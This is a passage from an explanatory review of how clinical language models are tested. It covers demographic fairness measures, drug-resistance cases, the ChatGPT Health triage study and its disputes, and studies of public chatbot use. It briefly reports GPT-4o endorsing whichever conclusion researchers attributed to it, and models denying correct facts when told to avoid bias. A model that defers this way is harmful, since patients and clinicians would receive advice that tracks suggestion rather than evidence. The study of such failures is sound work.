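$$\text{contextual awareness}=\frac{A}{A+W}$$

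If a benchmark has 1,000 questions where the correct answer differs between groups and 1,000 where it doesn't, a model that answers 600 of the first set correctly and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the second scores 0.60 on difference awareness (600/1,000) and 0.75 on contextual awareness (600/800). A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero on difference awareness, though it would pass every demographic swap test.

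GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B had nearly perfect scores on two popular fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on these measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then denied it.

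Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can often recognize the differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models first decide whether group membership should matter and then answer the question. Of the five methods they compared, this one gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. They tested only questions about values, and Wang's team also left out medical reasons for treating groups differently, so it isn't clear how well the two-step method would work in medicine.

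Models may not be able to take the first step reliably. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) asked models whether the patient's gender was relevant to a case and whether it was necessary. When told to act as a man, Llama 3.1 8B called gender necessary in 20% of digestive cases but relevant in only 13%, which is contradictory because anything necessary is also relevant. GPT-4.1 was more consistent when its assigned gender changed.

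### When a model ignores a decisive fact

Cancer treatment provides a harder test, because one mutation can make a drug useless. Patients with the T315I mutation in the ABL1 gene, for instance, don't respond to imatinib. Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, gave ten models 1,464 cases in which expert-run databases listed the patient's mutation as causing resistance to the proposed drug. The models should have advised against the drug or said the evidence was insufficient.

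On the main set of 312 resistance cases, the models recommended the drug or said to consider it 21.8% to 81.4% of the time. These rates are hard to interpret alone, because a model that agrees with every proposal will fail often without misreading anything. Ashrafi and Daneshjou also tested mutations that make a tumor respond to the drug, and compared the two kinds of case within the same gene and level of evidence.

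| Model | Endorsed drug, resistant tumor | Endorsed drug, responsive tumor | Matched difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 70.1% | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 69.4% | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 79.9% | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.4% | 86.8% | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.4% | 82.3% | −2.1 |

Qwen gave almost the same answers whether the mutation made the drug work or fail. That stability would look like a strength in an invariance test.

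The models could often produce the relevant information. In a separate session, GPT-4o mini correctly identified the mutation as the cause of resistance in 88.5% of the cases, yet it had endorsed the drug in 78.3% of the cases it identified correctly. When the researchers gave GPT-4o its own correct conclusion, its endorsements in such cases fell from 60.5% to 0.9%. When they told it that it had reached the opposite conclusion, endorsements rose to 95.2%. GPT-4o's answers seem to have followed whichever conclusion the researchers attributed to it.

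These failure rates depend heavily on the answer key. A second database confirmed resistance in only 41 of the 312 cases, and four models endorsed the drug in at most one of those. No clinicians answered the cases for comparison. Ashrafi and Daneshjou also chose the matched comparison after seeing that their planned analysis found a significant effect in only three of nine models.

### Hiding demographics from the model

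In EQUITRIAGE, removing the patient's name, age and sex nearly eliminated Gemini's rating changes with little loss of accuracy. These details have to be removed before the text reaches the model. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on 65 non-medical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how far each model's answers were from the answers it gave when race and gender were absent.

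When GPT-4.1 was told a patient's race and gender, its answers differed by an average of 3.85 on the log-odds scale from those it gave without that information. Telling it to ignore race and gender raised the difference to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them raised it to 9.24, although these instructions did reduce some of the gaps between groups. Adding a redacted copy of the case didn't help if the original was still in the conversation. Sending only the redacted copy to a new session removes the influence of the stated facts.

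Hiding patient demographics removes some facts that matter in medicine. A model needs the patient's sex to interpret a creatinine level correctly and to determine when to consider pregnancy, and it needs the patient's age to assess chest pain properly. Hiding the labels also leaves indirect clues to race in the notes.

A model may also assume patient details that a case leaves out. When Tsintsiper and colleagues omitted the patient's sex and made four models choose one, all four always chose male for cardiology and female for rheumatology. But the 50 cases were spread over 44 specialties, so each of these results probably comes from only one or two cases. When the models could decline to choose, they did so 58% to 100% of the time. A forced guess also doesn't show that a model assumes a sex when it gives advice.

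Race is usually the safest attribute to hide from the model, because it seldom changes the right treatment once the findings are known. Hiding age or sex is much riskier. A hospital could instead run the model with and without those details, in separate sessions, and have a clinician decide whether the patient's age or sex justifies any consistent difference in the advice.

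## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

Most tests of clinical language models present a complete written case and prescribe how the model must answer. In actual use, patients leave out details, ask follow-up questions and decide what to do with the advice. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026, shows how hard it can be to predict from test results how a model will behave with patients.

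### The ChatGPT Health test

Two days after the launch, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing the service's triage advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each written as two vignettes. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The team varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes, or 960 prompts. The team sent each prompt once, in a new conversation.

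ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A to monitor the problem at home, B to see a doctor within weeks, C to see one within 24 to 48 hours, or D to go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the right answers. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes and either of two neighboring letters for the other half, the study's "edge cases".

The service under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), choosing C each time. It also over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses to problems that patients could have monitored at home, mostly by one level, but sent none of those patients to the emergency department. The table shows how often it under-triaged each emergency. The 51.6% excludes the four conditions in the last row, which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested later.

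| Emergency | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only | Under-triaged, findings added |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood) | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

In the asthma case, the service's output mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, a sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The ketoacidosis results amount to a failed directional test. In five variants, blood results that confirmed an emergency lowered the urgency the service assigned, which such results should never do.

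Of the four things the team varied, only reassurance from family or friends had a significant effect, and only in edge cases. In those cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a reassuring remark and 8 of 240 without one. These counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5, while the published ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between vignettes. Adding a line about a barrier to care made much less difference (23 shifts with it, 17 without), so the effect of reassurance probably didn't come just from adding text.

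The shifts were almost evenly split, with 21 toward less urgent care and 19 toward more, though Ramaswamy and colleagues write in their abstract that most were toward less urgent care, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) repeats this. In the urgent and emergency cases with one right answer, under-triage was slightly less common with reassurance (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be chance. The study is therefore good evidence that reassurance made borderline recommendations less stable, but not that it made the service less cautious.

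The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but their data are too limited to support their description of the service as showing resistance to demographic bias. In the same cases, the service under-triaged in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The plausible range for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points in favor of Black patients to 14 points against them. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients, so the test compared prompts that stated a race with prompts that didn't.

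The net gap of three responses equals the gap in a single vignette, the ketoacidosis case with blood results, where the service under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. These numbers are too small to distinguish bias from chance.

### How much 960 responses can show

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that asthma accounted for most of the failures. The reviewer also objected that the team hadn't really run 960 separate tests of the service, because the 16 variants rarely changed the outcome.

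Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the emergency sample was small, but argued that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. They had added the four textbook emergencies in response to earlier comments, and including these would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general, because the team didn't choose the conditions to represent the emergencies patients ask about.

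A standard formula shows how little the extra variants add to such an estimate. If $n$ responses come in groups of $m$ variants of the same vignette, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the responses within a group are. It is 0 if two variants of one vignette are no more alike than two unrelated cases, and 1 if every variant of a vignette gets the same result. The published counts give a $\rho$ of roughly 0.62 for the four original emergency vignettes, so the 64 responses are worth about

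$$\frac{64}{1+15\times 0.62}\approx 6$$

independent ones. The margin of error around the 51.6% then grows from about 12 percentage points to about 40. Even six is generous, because the four vignettes describe only two scenarios.

The extra variants are still useful for measuring the effect of an edit.

### What happened when the answer format changed

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these instructions affected the results. They work in Australia, where ChatGPT Health wasn't available, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through APIs.

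The first version of their paper, from March 2026, included an asthma case of their own, which they ran 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

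The team also ran the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without test results, using the 16 original variants of each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for every variant, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants. Most of this variation was due to reassurance from family or friends. Across both conditions, Opus recommended emergency care for 13 of the 16 variants without reassurance and 3 of the 16 with it. A reassuring remark can therefore mislead a model even in a clear emergency, although the ChatGPT Health test found no such effect.

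In October 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a larger experiment that reversed their main result. They took one variant of each of the 60 original vignettes and asked a language model to rewrite it as a patient's message without changing the facts. A physician judged that eight of the rewrites had changed the content or urgency, and the team replaced them. Six models then answered the cases in several formats.

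| Format | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

Letting the models answer patients' messages freely gave the highest rate of under-triage, but removing only the answer instructions from the original prompts made little difference to overall accuracy. The results probably differ because the two experiments used different cases. In the first study, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care on the original asthma prompt but not after the researchers removed the answer instructions. The team changed its title to match the new evidence. The March title gave the format, "not model capability", as the cause, and the October title says "not only model capability".

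The scoring accounts for some of the 50%. Every free answer that counted as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has no level between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), so the two language models that graded the answers scored this advice as C. In 60% of all free answers, more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading.

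A physician on the team reviewed a sample weighted toward hard-to-grade answers and rated 20 of 23 clinically safe. The physician's choice of urgency fell within the original study's accepted range in only six of 15 disputed cases, so some apparent errors may reflect disagreement between clinicians. But this was one physician's opinion, and three physicians using published guidelines had classed both conditions as emergencies. Same-day advice could still be too slow for a patient with ketoacidosis, and conditional advice works only if the patient checks the right things.

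The critique makes the 51.6% a poor estimate of how often patients would get dangerous advice, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. In the released data for the same single variants that Fraile Navarro's team used, the service was right in 80% of cases and under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that they collected new answers in each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

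*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), by Fraile Navarro and a partly different team, looked for the cause of these failures in three small open models. While a model processed a case, its internal activity distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whether or not it had to answer with a letter. This information was weaker at the point where the model chose the letter, so the models may encode that a case is an emergency and still pick the wrong option. But requiring a letter improved some models' performance and worsened others', so testers can't correct for the format with a fixed adjustment.

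### How OpenAI and the original researchers responded

OpenAI objected that people are meant to use ChatGPT Health in a conversation. *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski's newsletter article about medical AI tests, quotes a member of the company's health team who described a rerun with free-form answers, in which the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. Asking may be a sensible first response, but it doesn't show what the model would advise once the patient had answered. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, so an independent rerun would be more convincing.

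Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply to Fraile Navarro's team. A peer reviewer had raised a similar objection, suggesting free-text answers and prompts closer to what patients write. They responded that using answer letters made scoring reproducible, acknowledged that they hadn't tested any other wording, and listed the forced choice as a limitation.

DHInsights reports that the researchers acknowledged that the service is designed for conversation but pointed out that their vignettes were clear and standardized. In the paper, they argue that the service is unlikely to do better with the incomplete descriptions that patients give. That may be true of a single message, but in a conversation the service could ask for the missing facts.

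### Products and models keep changing

Testing a model through a programming interface can miss faults in the product built on it. For example, ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. For one patient in Ramaswamy's test, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt included no blood results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Normal blood results don't make suicidal thoughts less serious, so the service failed an invariance test. The scoring of letters can't explain this failure.

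Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. In their paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern inverted relative to clinical severity, because the banner appeared less reliably for patients who had identified a method. But they told the reviewers they had found no systematic relationship with severity, which fits the data better. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, all the banners for those who had identified a method came from one scenario, and all the banners for those who hadn't came from another.

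The two teams also tested different models. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists GPT-5 mini as the model behind the service, based on the study's log. Fraile Navarro's team didn't test that model, so some of the disagreement could come from the difference in models rather than the format.

Newer models can give less accurate triage advice than older ones. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 descriptions of symptoms that people had posted online, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and accuracy did not improve overall with newer releases. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right about 52% of the time, and all but one of its 217 errors in 450 answers were over-triage. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies,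 too few to measure how often these models miss one.

Users can't rely on a model's stated confidence to identify bad advice. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the available confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. The difference was no longer significant when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette.

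### When members of the public use a chatbot

A vignette leaves out much of the work of a medical consultation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that most tests start after someone has turned the patient's problem into a clear description, which doctors do by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis.

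In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens when ordinary people have to describe a medical problem. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to act out, and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever the participant would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

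| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The participants without an assigned chatbot did just as well as the chatbot users at choosing the level of care, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, down from 94.9% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts. Fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition in their final answer, so many didn't use a correct suggestion they had received. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions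 per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones.

Small differences in wording may have mattered here too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. This resembles a failed invariance test in real use, although the difference could be random variation.

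The usual tests didn't predict these failures. Bean and colleagues found little correlation between participants' results and the models' scores on MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The team also replaced the participants with simulated patients. These named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, but their scores for each scenario had no relationship with those of real participants. That is a reason for caution about tests that use a language model as the patient, such as MedDialBench.

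The study is limited because it ran in late 2024 with models that are now old, and its participants were acting out an illness instead of experiencing one. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly, but a higher exam score wouldn't be evidence that they do.

Professionals can also misuse good advice. Kucharski describes a study of nearly 1,500 patient visits at Kenyan clinics where staff used an AI decision tool. The tool's recommendations followed local guidelines 99% of the time, but clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for editing their notes. When they acted on its suggestions, they were more likely to adopt harmful ones than beneficial ones.

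### What a test report should state

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend comparing letter answers with free-text answers to the same cases, and reporting how often the graders disagree. They also recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it answers written in advance, which they call the most important missing experiment in the field. This experiment would suit tests based on edits, because a tester could use the same answers for both versions of a patient and see whether the model asks different questions.

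A report on an edit-based test should also state:

- the exact prompt, the model version, the dates, and whether the tester used the public product or a programming interface
- the number of separate scenarios, as well as the number of responses
- how often answers changed when the tester repeated the same prompt or made a harmless change of similar length
- how many changes went in each direction, and for which patients
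- who decided that the edit shouldn't affect the right answer, and how clinicians answered the same versions
- whether the tester fixed the edits in advance or searched for ones that worked, and how many attempts the search allowed

TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist published in 2025 for medical studies of language models, covers some of these items, including the prompts. It is a reporting standard, so researchers can follow it by disclosing a limitation without fixing it, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with their single prompt template.

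The law sets broader duties but doesn't prescribe a particular test. In the US, a 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers decision tools used by health providers and insurers that receive federal health funding. From May 2025, it required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk that using these tools leads to discrimination. Swap tests could help, though they miss indirect clues to race. The rule generally doesn't cover a chatbot that a patient uses on their own at home.

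The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes emergency patient triage as a high-risk use and applies similar requirements to AI in many medical devices. Developers must examine their data for bias and state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the act sets no maximum flip rate. The original deadlines were August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

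A developer's stated purpose for a consumer chatbot partly determines whether the European requirements cover it. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people use such products for triage anyway, and that regulators may need to require safety tests before release, as they do for medical devices.
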